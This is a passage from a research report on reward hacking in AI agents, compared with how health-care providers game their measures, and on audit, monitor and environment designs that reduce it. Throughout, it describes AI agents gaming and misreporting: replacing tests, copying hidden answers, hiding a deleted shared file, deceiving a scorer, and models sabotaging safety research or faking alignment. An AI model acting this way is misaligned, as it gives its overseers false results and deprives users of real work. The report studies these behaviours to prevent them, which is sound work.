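| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan ran each variant only five times, so small differences could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

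There is less evidence from everyday use. Rogero describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce read transcripts of real coding sessions. Agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

### Did the score teach them to cheat?

An agent can start cheating during a test without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated while the record was still empty. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent cheated. A high rate of cheating in a test can therefore come partly from the instructions or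 from other agents' example. Hospitals may also influence each other, since non-profit hospitals upcoded more in areas where for-profit hospitals had a larger market share.

Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives better evidence about the effect of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models this way in eight settings. In every pair, the model cheated more after reinforcement learning, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The larger increase in coding fits with the models' training, since all of them had trained on mathematics and coding problems. But the earlier models sometimes did not get far enough in a complicated task to be able to cheat, so some of the increase may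 reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness.

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, cheated in 0.6 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned by reinforcement learning alone, cheated in 13.9 per cent, and its rate was higher on all four families of tasks. The models differ in everything that happened after their initial training, so part of the gap may come from good examples making V3 more honest, rather than from reinforcement learning making R1-Zero less honest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a much smaller increase, of 56 per cent, between V3 and another sibling, DeepSeek-R1. V3 cheated less in both comparisons, but the size of the difference depends on the tasks and on the rest of the training.

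Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, including explicit plans to make tests pass without doing the work. Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that tested what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with what it believed the grader would reward. o3 strongly favoured the grader over the instructions, and increasingly so as training went on.

This is good evidence that training on scores makes models more likely to cheat. It is less clear how much of the cheating in finished models comes from particular tricks that earned high scores during training, because a model could also learn a general habit of pursuing high scores from rollouts in which it didn't cheat.

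### Do more capable models cheat more?

The findings conflict. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps among more capable models. Rogero cites a report by the coding company Cursor and a benchmark named ImpossibleBench, which both mostly found the opposite. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT models in the Cursor report and Claude in ImpossibleBench. AISI found no clear trend.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. SpecBench counts unfinished work as hacking, so models that are weaker at programming will look worse even if they never try to cheat. ImpossibleBench uses tests that nobody can pass honestly, so greater skill cannot help a model pass honestly, but it may help the model find a way to cheat. On ordinary tasks, greater ability makes it easier both to solve the problem honestly and to find a shortcut.

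Gray Swan's results suggest that how often a model cheats depends less on its ability than on the rest of its training. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models and had the lowest cheating rate. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. But a low rate on ordinary tasks may not last on harder ones, because the two most honest models in Thaman's study began to cheat when the tasks became harder. AISI warns that even if the rate stays constant, cheating by a more capable model could be harder to detect and do more damage.

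### Counterparts in health care

Much of what these agents do resembles how health care providers gamed their measures:

| Behaviour | Health care | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying the check without doing the work | Ambulance services "corrected" response times to meet a target | Agents memorise the answers to visible tests, or summarise an article that is missing |
| Changing what is counted | Nursing homes added diagnoses that removed residents from a measure | Agents withhold a rating link from angry customers, or count invalid sales towards a quota |
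| Omitting failures from the report | Hospitals relabelled or failed to report infections | Agents hide errors, or do damage and do not mention it |

An experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues is the closest match to the health care cases. They told a customer-service agent to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and some models left it out more often when the customer was hostile. Like a nursing home that falsely codes residents as having schizophrenia, the agent improved its average by excluding cases that would have lowered it, without serving anyone better.

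AI agents, like health care providers, also leave out failures. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Asking an agent directly does not reliably uncover such failures. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, though in some cases they may have misunderstood the rules.

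Agents have also looked for other ways to cheat when researchers blocked the easiest one, as some insurers did when Medicare changed its payment formula.

Some of the agents' methods have no real counterpart in health care. An agent may be able to alter the program that grades it, whereas a hospital can falsify a claim but cannot rewrite Medicare's payment software. An agent can also search for a stored copy of the correct answer, but a hospital has none to find because nobody has written down each patient's true condition. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, after exchanging messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

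Some of the providers' methods are equally hard to find among agents. Insurers can attract members who cost less than others with the same diagnosis, and the simulated hospital teams in Medi-Sim turned away complex patients when audits made upcoding risky. In training, the developer normally chooses the tasks, so an agent has little chance to select easy ones. Coding diagnoses more completely has no close counterpart either, because an automated test usually checks the agent's program directly, and describing the same program more fully doesn't raise the score. The nearest case is when a human evaluator reads the agent's account of its work, since a more thorough account can raise the score without being false.

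## Which audit and grading designs have reduced reward hacking in training?

Changes to audits, rewards and test environments have cut reward hacking sharply in training experiments, in some cases to almost nothing. Most of these experiments used small models and environments with one known hack. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled experiments, which studied how a developer should allocate a limited number of expensive checks.

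In the main experiment, a model solves programming problems from the website LeetCode. The weak verifier, an easy-to-run check that the model can fool, runs a test function on the model's code. A loophole lets the model write this function, so it can make any answer pass. The strong verifier runs the problem's real tests, which the model cannot replace. An attempt that passes the weak verifier but fails the strong one is a hack. The developer has to decide which attempts that pass the weak verifier to send to the strong one, and what reward to give a detected hack.

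### What a caught hack should earn

Li and colleagues used group-relative training, in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and the algorithm scores each attempt against its siblings. In the simplest version,

advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Many versions also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes its size but not its sign.

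Let *a* be the reward for passing the weak verifier and *b* the reward for a well-formed attempt that fails it. In the LeetCode experiment *a* is 3.5 and *b* is 0.5. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts at a hard problem are hacks and the other twelve fail. The table shows what happens if the developer checks all four passes:

| Reward for each hack | Group average | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
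|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (*a*, no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (*b*) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (2*b* − *a*) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

A hack is a failed attempt, but giving it the failure reward *b* leaves all 16 attempts with the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group and remains as likely to hack as before. The reward 2*b* − *a* is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward *a* is above it. Giving this reward to a hack exactly reverses the push towards hacking that the pass reward would create.

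The choice matters most when no attempt in the group solves the problem honestly. If some do, they raise the group's average reward, so a caught hack that earns *b* already has a negative advantage.

The reward for a caught hack made a large difference in training. Li and colleagues did one run with each of two rewards, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. In the last ten steps, 46 per cent of attempts were hacks when a caught hack earned 0.5, compared with 0.04 per cent when it earned −2.5. Checking every pass did not reliably stop hacking with a reward of 0.5, and three such runs ended with 21, 1 and 8 per cent hacks. All three runs with −2.5 ended with none.

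One likely reason is that some attempts solve the problem correctly and replace the tests anyway. These attempts earn the full reward, so training keeps reinforcing test replacement, which becomes a hack whenever the solution is wrong. A reward of 0.5 for caught hacks may be too weak to counter this.

### Which attempts to check

A hack gains most from going uncaught when few of its siblings pass, because the group average is then low. When the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, and the attempts that do not pass all earn *b*, the advantage of an uncaught hack in a group of *K* attempts with *k* passes is

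√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)].

In a group of 16, this is 3.75 if the hack is the only pass and 0.25 if 15 attempts pass, so a check usually does more good in a group with few passes. Li and colleagues' rule is to sort the groups by number of passes, check every pass in the group with the fewest, and work upwards until the budget runs out.

They prove that this rule leaves the smallest total push towards hacks if the value of a check never rises with the number of passes in its group. The proof resembles filling a bag with the items worth most for their weight. It covers only rules that check whole groups, choose them by their number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward.

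Li and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They started from a point in training where about 24 per cent of attempts were hacks and trained for 40 more steps. The strong verifier checked a third of the weak passes, and each caught hack earned −2.5. Apart from the single run without audits, they ran each design three times:

| Passes that the strong verifier checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
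|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual passes chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

Random audits did little or nothing to reduce hacking, while targeted audits with the same penalty and budget rule removed nearly all of it within about ten steps. The targeted audits also needed only about half as many checks, because the budget was a share of the passes, and passes fell as hacking disappeared. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 per cent of targeted checks found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 per cent of checks on random groups.

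The result carried over to problems outside the training set, where the model hacked in at most 0.3 per cent of attempts after targeted audits and in 49 to 62 per cent after audits of random groups. But it solved about as many of these problems correctly in either case, so in this experiment stopping the hacks made the score more accurate without noticeably improving the model's programming.

The audits also had to be frequent enough. Checking 20 per cent of passes worked in both runs, but checking 10 per cent left hacking at 40 and 45 per cent. A heavier penalty made up for rarer audits only briefly here, although the deterrence formula implies that it could do so. With a penalty of −11.5 and 10 per cent of passes checked, hacking fell to about 2 per cent, then rose again, reaching 45 per cent when training continued.

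Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a heavier penalty, because no advantage in a group of 16 can fall below −3.75. In one run, multiplying the whole change in the audited groups' advantages by about three did work.

### What the alternatives cost in accuracy

In the second environment, Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It also writes the target into its solution file, so it can cheat by changing the target to whatever its formula produces. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and checked 28 per cent of passes. In a single run, the hacking rate was 50 per cent with audits of random groups and 0.1 per cent with targeted audits.

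Statisticians have a standard remedy for partial audits, which is to check cases at random and scale up each correction to stand for the cases nobody checked. In Countdown-Code a pass earns 1.2, and the reflected reward for a hack is −0.8. With 28 per cent of passes checked, the scaled reward for a caught hack is

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28 = −5.94.

On average, a hack then receives the same reward as it would under a full audit. Li and colleagues tried this method and another that scales the advantages of whole groups. Both reduced hacking to about 2 per cent or less. However, the resulting models solved fewer new problems than the model trained with targeted audits, by 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points with scaled rewards and by 8.0 to 11.5 points with scaled advantages. In two of the runs, models trained with targeted audits solved about 52 per cent of the problems, while those trained with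 scaled rewards solved 41 and 45 per cent.

A full audit stayed within about two points of the targeted audits, which needed only 28 per cent as many checks. Since the scaled methods imitate a full audit on average, their lower accuracy must come from the randomness of individual updates and from how they spread the checks across groups. Li and colleagues could not tell which part of the randomness lowered accuracy. Developers comparing audit designs should measure accuracy as well as hacking, because several designs that stop hacking differ widely in what the model learns.

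They also found a way to screen designs that takes little compute. Before training, they used about 1,000 problems to calculate the total push towards hacks that would remain under a design. The sign of this total correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance. Its size was less useful, since one design had a better value than the targeted audits but did worse in training.

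Nobody has shown that these results hold for the much larger models that leading developers train. The runs were short and began after hacking had emerged, so hacking might return later. The analysis also assumes a reliable strong verifier. Both environments had one, and it was practical to run it on everything. On a task such as writing a large program, even the best available check may miss some failures, and training would then push the model towards them.

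### Why a developer needs information from outside the weak verifier

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that studying a weak verifier's results more closely cannot, in general, replace strong checks. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check grades the attempts.) If a verifier accepts 80 of 100 answers, its record looks the same whether all 80 are correct or 40 of them are wrong. No analysis of that record alone can therefore reliably detect the wrong answers, and no adjustment based on it is guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct ones.

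The proof assumes that the developer has no other information about which answers are correct, but audits supply some. Moya and colleagues show that audits can reduce hacks while increasing correct answers, under two main conditions. The audits must cover the hacks that the model produces, and the correction must outweigh the incentive to hack that the verifier's reward creates. Partial coverage can be enough if the hacks that the audits catch resemble the ones they miss.

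The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, which had to replace a string of digits according to rules. The weak verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With audits of a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2 per cent of the trained model's answers were correct, compared with 97.2 per cent with full audits.

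Random audits failed in Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs but worked on Moya and colleagues' digit strings. The digit-string task had one simple hack, so the audited quarter of the cases may have been representative of the rest. Moya and colleagues also used a different correction, which leaves the verifier's reward in place and adds a separate push away from the audited hacks. When Li and colleagues tried a version of this correction in Countdown-Code, hacking rose to 65 per cent. This was not a clean test, because they had to modify the method after the original made the model collapse within one step, but it suggests that the success on digit strings may not carry over to harder tasks.

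Moya and colleagues' simulations also suggest that acting early helps. When hacks made up 10 per cent of accepted answers at the start, training on the weak verifier raised the share of correct answers, but when they made up half, that share fell from the beginning. Hacks contribute to the reward in proportion to how common they are, so training favours them more strongly as they spread.

### Penalties from imperfect monitors

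If no strong verifier exists, a developer can use a monitor that looks for signs of cheating. The monitor may be a judge, which is another language model that reads each attempt, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested both in the LeetCode environment they had built, with ten runs of each design. When they simply penalised every flagged attempt, most runs still ended in hacking.

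Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, so low accuracy was not the main problem with the real monitors. With the 90 per cent monitor, honest attempts received a higher average reward (about 1.25) than hacks (0.8). A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of hack every time, and training against it can teach a model to conceal what it does.

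Tests before training are a poor guide to how well a monitor will work. Four monitors scored about equally well on such tests, but the more capable ones generally worked better once training began. The model solved 19.4 per cent of problems after training with the most capable monitor and 12.7 per cent after training with the standard one.

Penalties could also be too weak or too strong. Light or rare penalties did nothing to stop hacking. Under the heaviest penalties, which grew as the monitor rated hacking more likely, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs.

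Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent on the easiest set. The earlier model of effort and inflation would predict this. But a developer cannot rely on easy problems for long, because a model also has to learn to solve hard ones.

Wong and colleagues then combined the most promising changes in two other environments. One rewarded a medical chatbot partly for agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, and the other rewarded biographies for containing many facts, which encouraged the model to invent them. In the biography environment, a better judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems together reduced the rate of invention by 86 percentage points, to about its level before training. A probe reduced it by only 9 points. In the medical environment, the judge and the probe each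 reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward.

An earlier workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, used the same kinds of coding and medical environments and reported that its best methods matched training without a loophole. It also reported that results varied between runs, which is a reason to give more weight to the later study's ten runs per design.

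A large developer has reported much better results from a monitor in its own training. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models describes training an agent to repair software. The monitor examined the agent's commands, file access and internet use for known shortcuts, such as looking up the published repair, and reduced the reward for the steps involved. The results are averages over three sets of test problems:

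| Share of attempts | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All recorded passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The recorded pass rate fell while passes without a flagged shortcut rose by half, so a developer who looked only at the score would have preferred the worse agent. But the team used the same monitor to set the penalties and count the hacks. Any shortcut it did not detect was counted as honest work, so the true improvement may be smaller. To limit this problem, the team periodically reviewed a sample of attempts during training and added new shortcuts to the list.

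Another approach is to train the monitor against an opponent before using it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did this for reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and then grade a model's answers. They trained one model to earn high rewards by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, while an "auditor" learned to recognise its answers from the reward model's internal activity. They then froze the auditor and trained a fresh model with

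adjusted reward = original reward × (auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine)^γ,

where γ sets the severity. If γ is 2, an answer with an original reward of 10 keeps 8.1 when the auditor is 90 per cent confident and only 0.4 when it is 20 per cent confident.

With the Llama-3.1-8B model, this reduced gaming of coding tests from 56.9 to 18.4 per cent, while the share of problems solved rose slightly, from 37.1 to 38.4 per cent. Much of the benefit came from using the auditor throughout training. When Beigi and colleagues instead used the opponent's answers once to retrain the reward model, gaming fell only to 32.3 per cent.

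But 18.4 per cent is still far above the 3.8 per cent before this training. The method reduces the reward for a suspected hack but doesn't make it negative. In group-relative training, a hack could keep a positive advantage if its reduced reward were still higher than the reward for a failure, though Beigi and colleagues used a different training algorithm. Their auditors also worked less well on unfamiliar hacks. On another model, an auditor trained on answers that flattered the user reduced the gaming of coding tests only from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent.

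### Removing the shortcut

Developers may not need to catch hacks that the environment prevents. Thaman compared ordinary test environments with hardened ones, which checked each step more strictly, protected the grading files and limited access to other files. Hardening cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a relative fall of 87.7 per cent, while the share of tasks solved stayed almost the same (83.2 and 82.8 per cent). Stricter protection of the grading process alone reduced exploits by 41.5 per cent, and restricting file access alone reduced them by 36.9 per cent.

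In one ordinary environment, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. Instead, it copied the answers from a hidden file it found. When the folder containing that file was removed, o3 did the task honestly. Thaman did not train models in the hardened environments, but cheating cannot earn a reward if it cannot succeed, so there is good reason to expect that training in them would reduce hacking, provided that no other shortcut remains.

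That condition is hard to meet. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to cheat on 1,860 tasks, and the models succeeded on 22 per cent of them. They then built a system to repair the tasks automatically. It first moves grading to a separate area that the agent cannot edit. One copy of a fairly weak model then looks for ways to cheat while another fixes each weakness, and the search repeats on the repaired version. The system accepts a repair only if known honest solutions still pass and a fresh attempt can solve the task.

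Zeng and colleagues measured the results on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with stronger models that had not taken part in the repairs. The figures for Claude Opus 5 are:

| Environment | Honest attempts that succeed | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed with the grading code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading area | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
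| After repeated repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separating the grading more than halved the success rate of ordinary attacks, but it hardly helped against an attacker that could read the grading code. Repeated repairs, each of them checked, helped against both, though most attacks by the code-reading attacker still succeeded. After a single round of unchecked repairs, the success rate of honest attempts fell to 83.0 per cent, because some repairs rejected legitimate solutions. The study measures deliberate attacks by finished models, so its rates do not estimate how often a model would cheat in training.

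Large developers have found similar gaps in their own environments. The Qwen Team had deleted later versions of the code from its software tasks and cut off internet access where the task did not need it. After that, attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, but attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall. Training would still have rewarded these retrievals, although they made up only 4 per cent of attempts.

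*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another developer's models, describes a similar problem in which building a task can leave traces of the solution. The developers combined cleaner environments with deliberate attacks, audits during training, and earlier training on examples of good conduct. The attacks uncovered many shortcuts that the developers had not seen in training and that their usual clean-up had missed.

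A grader can also remove a shortcut by checking the result more directly. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, judges that read the code gave higher scores to longer code, and the models wrote longer and longer code. The team replaced these judges with one that scored recordings of a program clicking through the page in a browser. Code length then stayed stable, and test scores were higher.

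### When learned hacking spreads to other misconduct

Some hacks will probably get past every audit, so it matters what else a model learns from them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also began to behave badly elsewhere. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims.

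The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. One such prompt included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The idea is that a model that cheats against its instructions may learn to break rules in general, while one that has permission learns only the shortcut.

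Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat scored worse on tests of other misconduct, including blackmail and framing a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but they scored about as well on these tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Training in a version of the environment without loopholes also avoided the worse scores.

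Inoculation prompting therefore limits the harm from reward hacking without stopping the hacking. It may make hacking more common during training, because the prompt permits it. A developer that uses inoculation prompting still needs audits or better environments to get the model to do its tasks as intended.

The evidence for it is also mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit in the models tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misconduct so that it appears only in certain contexts.

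The permission also seems to work only when it is part of the training prompts. Jose and Stastny tried giving it earlier, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful. Its answers then became more favourable to hacking, even when they were challenged. But after the model learned to hack, it behaved worse on the misconduct tests than models not trained on the documents.

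## Which lessons from health care carry over to training AI agents?

Studies of hospitals, insurers and nursing homes show that when a payer sees only part of a result, some of those it pays will change the record instead of the care. German hospitals moved at least 12,000 babies into a lower weight class, but a developer cannot use such figures to predict how many rollouts will contain a hack, because that depends on the model, the task and the grader. General relationships might carry over, such as the rule that when audits are rare, penalties must be much larger than the gain from cheating. AI experiments can test many of these relationships, and so far they support some and not others.

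### Do shared incentives predict similar behaviour?

The argument for comparing health care with AI training is that their incentives are similar. In both fields, the reward depends on an incomplete record, and some process makes well-rewarded behaviour more common. In a hospital that process may be a manager's decision, and in AI training it is an algorithm. The two processes can differ as long as both favour higher rewards. Lang and colleagues' theorem likewise does not depend on the process, because it compares the agent that looks best to evaluators with the one that is best and assumes nothing about how either came about.

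Critics of the comparison can reply that lessons relying on foresight, such as deterrence by threat, might fail for AI because training is not deliberate choice. A hospital executive can read Medicare's prices, work out how much using a code would earn and weigh that against the risk of prosecution, whereas a training algorithm only makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

Moya and colleagues show how hacking can grow without any foresight. In their idealised version of training, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers grows at the rate

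p(1 − p) × (L + q × d²),

where *p* is the share of attempts that pass and *q* is the share of passes that are hacks. The term *d* measures how much the changes to the model that would produce more hacks differ from those that would produce more correct answers. *L*, or "leakage", is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. Since q × d² is never negative, hacks grow relative to correct answers unless *L* is negative enough to cancel it.

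The contrast with hospitals is also less sharp than the objection suggests. Some false infection reports seem to have come from software defaults that nobody had a financial reason to fix, and some AI models respond to a reward without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading language models in simple grid worlds, where they earned high visible rewards but did poorly on hidden safety objectives. The paper calls such hacking a structural consequence of having capable models optimise partial objectives. That conclusion is rather strong, since these models had probably learned from scored tasks elsewhere, but the result suggests that a model can respond to a stated reward even after its training has ended, much as a provider responds to a price list.

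The general argument therefore still holds, but the objection limits what follows from it. Lessons about which behaviour a reward favours should carry over better than lessons about what an agent expects or fears.

### Testing the deterrence formula on AI training

Under the deterrence formula, a false code stops being profitable for a hospital once the chance of being caught exceeds g/(g + F), where *g* is the gain and *F* is the penalty beyond repayment. The calculation below is this report's own, and it applies the formula to a model using numbers from the LeetCode experiment of Li and colleagues.

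A hack that passes earns *a* = 3.5 and an honest failure earns *b* = 0.5, so the gain is 3. A caught hack earns 2*b* − *a* = −2.5, which is 3 less than an honest failure, so the penalty equals the gain and the threshold is one half. If an audit checks a share *p* of passes at random, a hack's expected reward exceeds that of an honest failure by

(1 − p)a + p(2b − a) − b = (1 − 2p)(a − b).

When the developer checks 33 per cent of passes, the average advantage of hacking is 0.34 × 3 = 1.02 points, which is consistent with the failure of random audits in that experiment. If a caught hack only lost its gain, the advantage would be 2.01 points and would not reach zero until the developer checked every pass.

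The same calculation gives a threshold for Li and colleagues' other random audits. Some of these results come from only one or two runs.

| Random audit | Passes checked | Reward for a caught hack | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, single passes | 33% | −2.5 | 50% | 46–56% hacks |
| Countdown-Code, whole groups | 28% | −0.8 | 50% | 50% hacks |
| Countdown-Code, single passes, without dividing by the standard deviation | 28% | −5.94 | 14% | Under 1% hacks |
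| Countdown-Code, single passes, with the division | 28% | −5.94 | 14% | 19% hacks |
| LeetCode, whole groups | 40% | −11.5 | 20% | Hacking persisted in both runs |
| LeetCode, single passes | 40% | −11.5 | 20% | Hacking stopped in one run but reached 14% in the other |

Every random audit below the threshold failed. Audits above it worked reliably only when the algorithm did not divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. The formula therefore predicts failure better than success.

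The formula is only approximate because it treats rewards like money, whereas group-relative training scores each attempt against the others in its group. Suppose a group contains only hacks and honest failures, and an audit catches every hack. Once the scores are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, any reward below that of an honest failure gives the hacks the same negative advantage, exactly as large as the positive one they would have had without an audit. Random audits would therefore have to cover more than half of such groups to discourage hacking, however heavy the penalty. For the same reason, a light penalty can be enough if the audit catches every hack in the group. In one run with targeted audits, a reward of −0.25 suppressed hacking, although the formula puts the threshold for so light a penalty at 80 per cent.

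Punishing one hack can also lead training to reinforce other hacks in the same group, whereas a fine on one hospital doesn't normally raise its neighbours' payments. In an example from Li and colleagues, a group of eight attempts contains four hacks and four honest failures, and the audit catches one hack. The heavy penalty gives the caught hack an advantage of −2.42 and lowers the group's average. As a result, each uncaught hack has an advantage of +0.59 and each honest failure has +0.17, so training still favours the uncaught hacks over the honest failures.

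Targeted audits are not subject to the 50 per cent limit because they concentrate the checks on some groups. In those groups *p* is 1, so a hack's expected reward is 3 points lower than an honest failure's. Hacks in the other groups keep their full reward but gain little from it, since most of their siblings pass too. The model uses the same trick on many problems, so discouraging it in the checked groups also makes it rarer in the others.

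Auditing the groups with the fewest passes works only while enough of the hacks are in those groups. When caught hacks earned the same as failures, hacking spread, and the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80 per cent. The eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than eight random groups. This resembles substitution by providers, except that hacks in the unaudited groups persisted because they were not caught, without the model having to choose those groups.

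### The lessons, design by design

| Design | Evidence from health care | Evidence from AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties beyond repayment | Mostly indirect support | Supported |
| Targeted audits | Promising, but unproven against false codes | Supported in two small environments |
| Independent data sources | Made published figures more accurate | Supported, most clearly where the second check tests the result itself |
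| Lower weight on easily inflated items | Saved money; effect on coding unknown | Contradicted by one test |
| Widened categories | No good estimate | Not tested directly; related designs helped |
| Tracking several outcomes | Exposed harm that a single target missed | Useful if some outcomes stay out of the reward |

**Two experiments support penalties that go beyond repayment.** A clawback takes back the money paid for individual false codes but leaves in place the software or routine that produced them. Wong and colleagues tested something similar in AI training. They used a monitor that never made a mistake to remove every real hack from the training data, but did not penalise the hacks. Hacking still broke out in four of ten runs. The model kept learning from correct solutions that also replaced the tests, and from failed attempts at hacking. In Li and colleagues' experiment with every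 pass checked, between 2 and 43 per cent of attempts still replaced the tests when a caught hack earned a reward of 0.5, compared with at most 0.12 per cent when it earned −2.5.

**Targeted audits.** Developers can borrow the principle of checking where undetected gaming would gain the most, but they need a different way to choose targets. Chang and colleagues rank insurers because some are more willing to game than others. In training, all the attempts come from one model, so the developer has to choose which attempts to check. Li and colleagues' rule for choosing them depends on group-relative scoring and has no basis in health care. The rule can probably be improved. In Countdown-Code, an ideal rule based on advance knowledge of which passes were hacks did as well with 648 checks as the targeted audits did with 1,403.

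**Independent data sources.** Medicare uses pharmacy claims to check nursing homes. AI training also needs independent information, because Moya and colleagues proved that a weak verifier's own record cannot reliably expose its errors. In the coding experiments, strong verifiers supplied the missing information. On tasks without such a check, developers often use a language model to grade answers against a checklist. A better grader reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a weak grader wrongly credited about seven times as many checklist items as a strong one. During training on medical questions, the share of newly credited items that three reference models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak grader and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one.

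**Lower weight on easily inflated items.** *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using an algorithm that scored answers by adding up item weights on checklists of 20 to 30 items. The model's score on such checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

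The checklist rewarded the equivalent of adding codes to a claim. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers and found that naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then tripled the weight of critical items, gave no weight to duplicates or items about formatting, and penalised needless tests. These changes did not improve the score on the physicians' criteria, which was 25.3.

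One likely reason is that many easy items still earned rewards, just as many heavily used codes still raise payments under Medicare's new formula for private insurers. That formula at least saved money, but a developer gains nothing by lowering rewards overall, because only differences between attempts matter. Cutting every reward by the same percentage, as Medicare does with insurers' risk scores, would not change the advantages if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

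Combining the checklist items into a few groups, each of which counts only if the answer satisfies every item in it, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9 with the wording unchanged. That recovered about a third of the loss. Having a judge read the whole checklist and give one overall mark did slightly better, at 36.7. On science questions, neither method recovered more than 3.2 points. Like Medicare's single price for diabetes, both methods remove the separate reward for each extra detail, but they are not the same as moving patients into a broader category.

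*Echo-N1* (2025), which trained a model for empathetic conversation, made the reward coarser in another way. It replaced a continuous score with a verdict that an answer was better or worse than a reference answer, which delayed the start of reward hacking. The German birth weight categories are a reason for caution, because they were also coarse and staff moved babies across the boundaries. A coarse reward removes the gain from small changes within a category but can concentrate gaming at the boundaries between categories.

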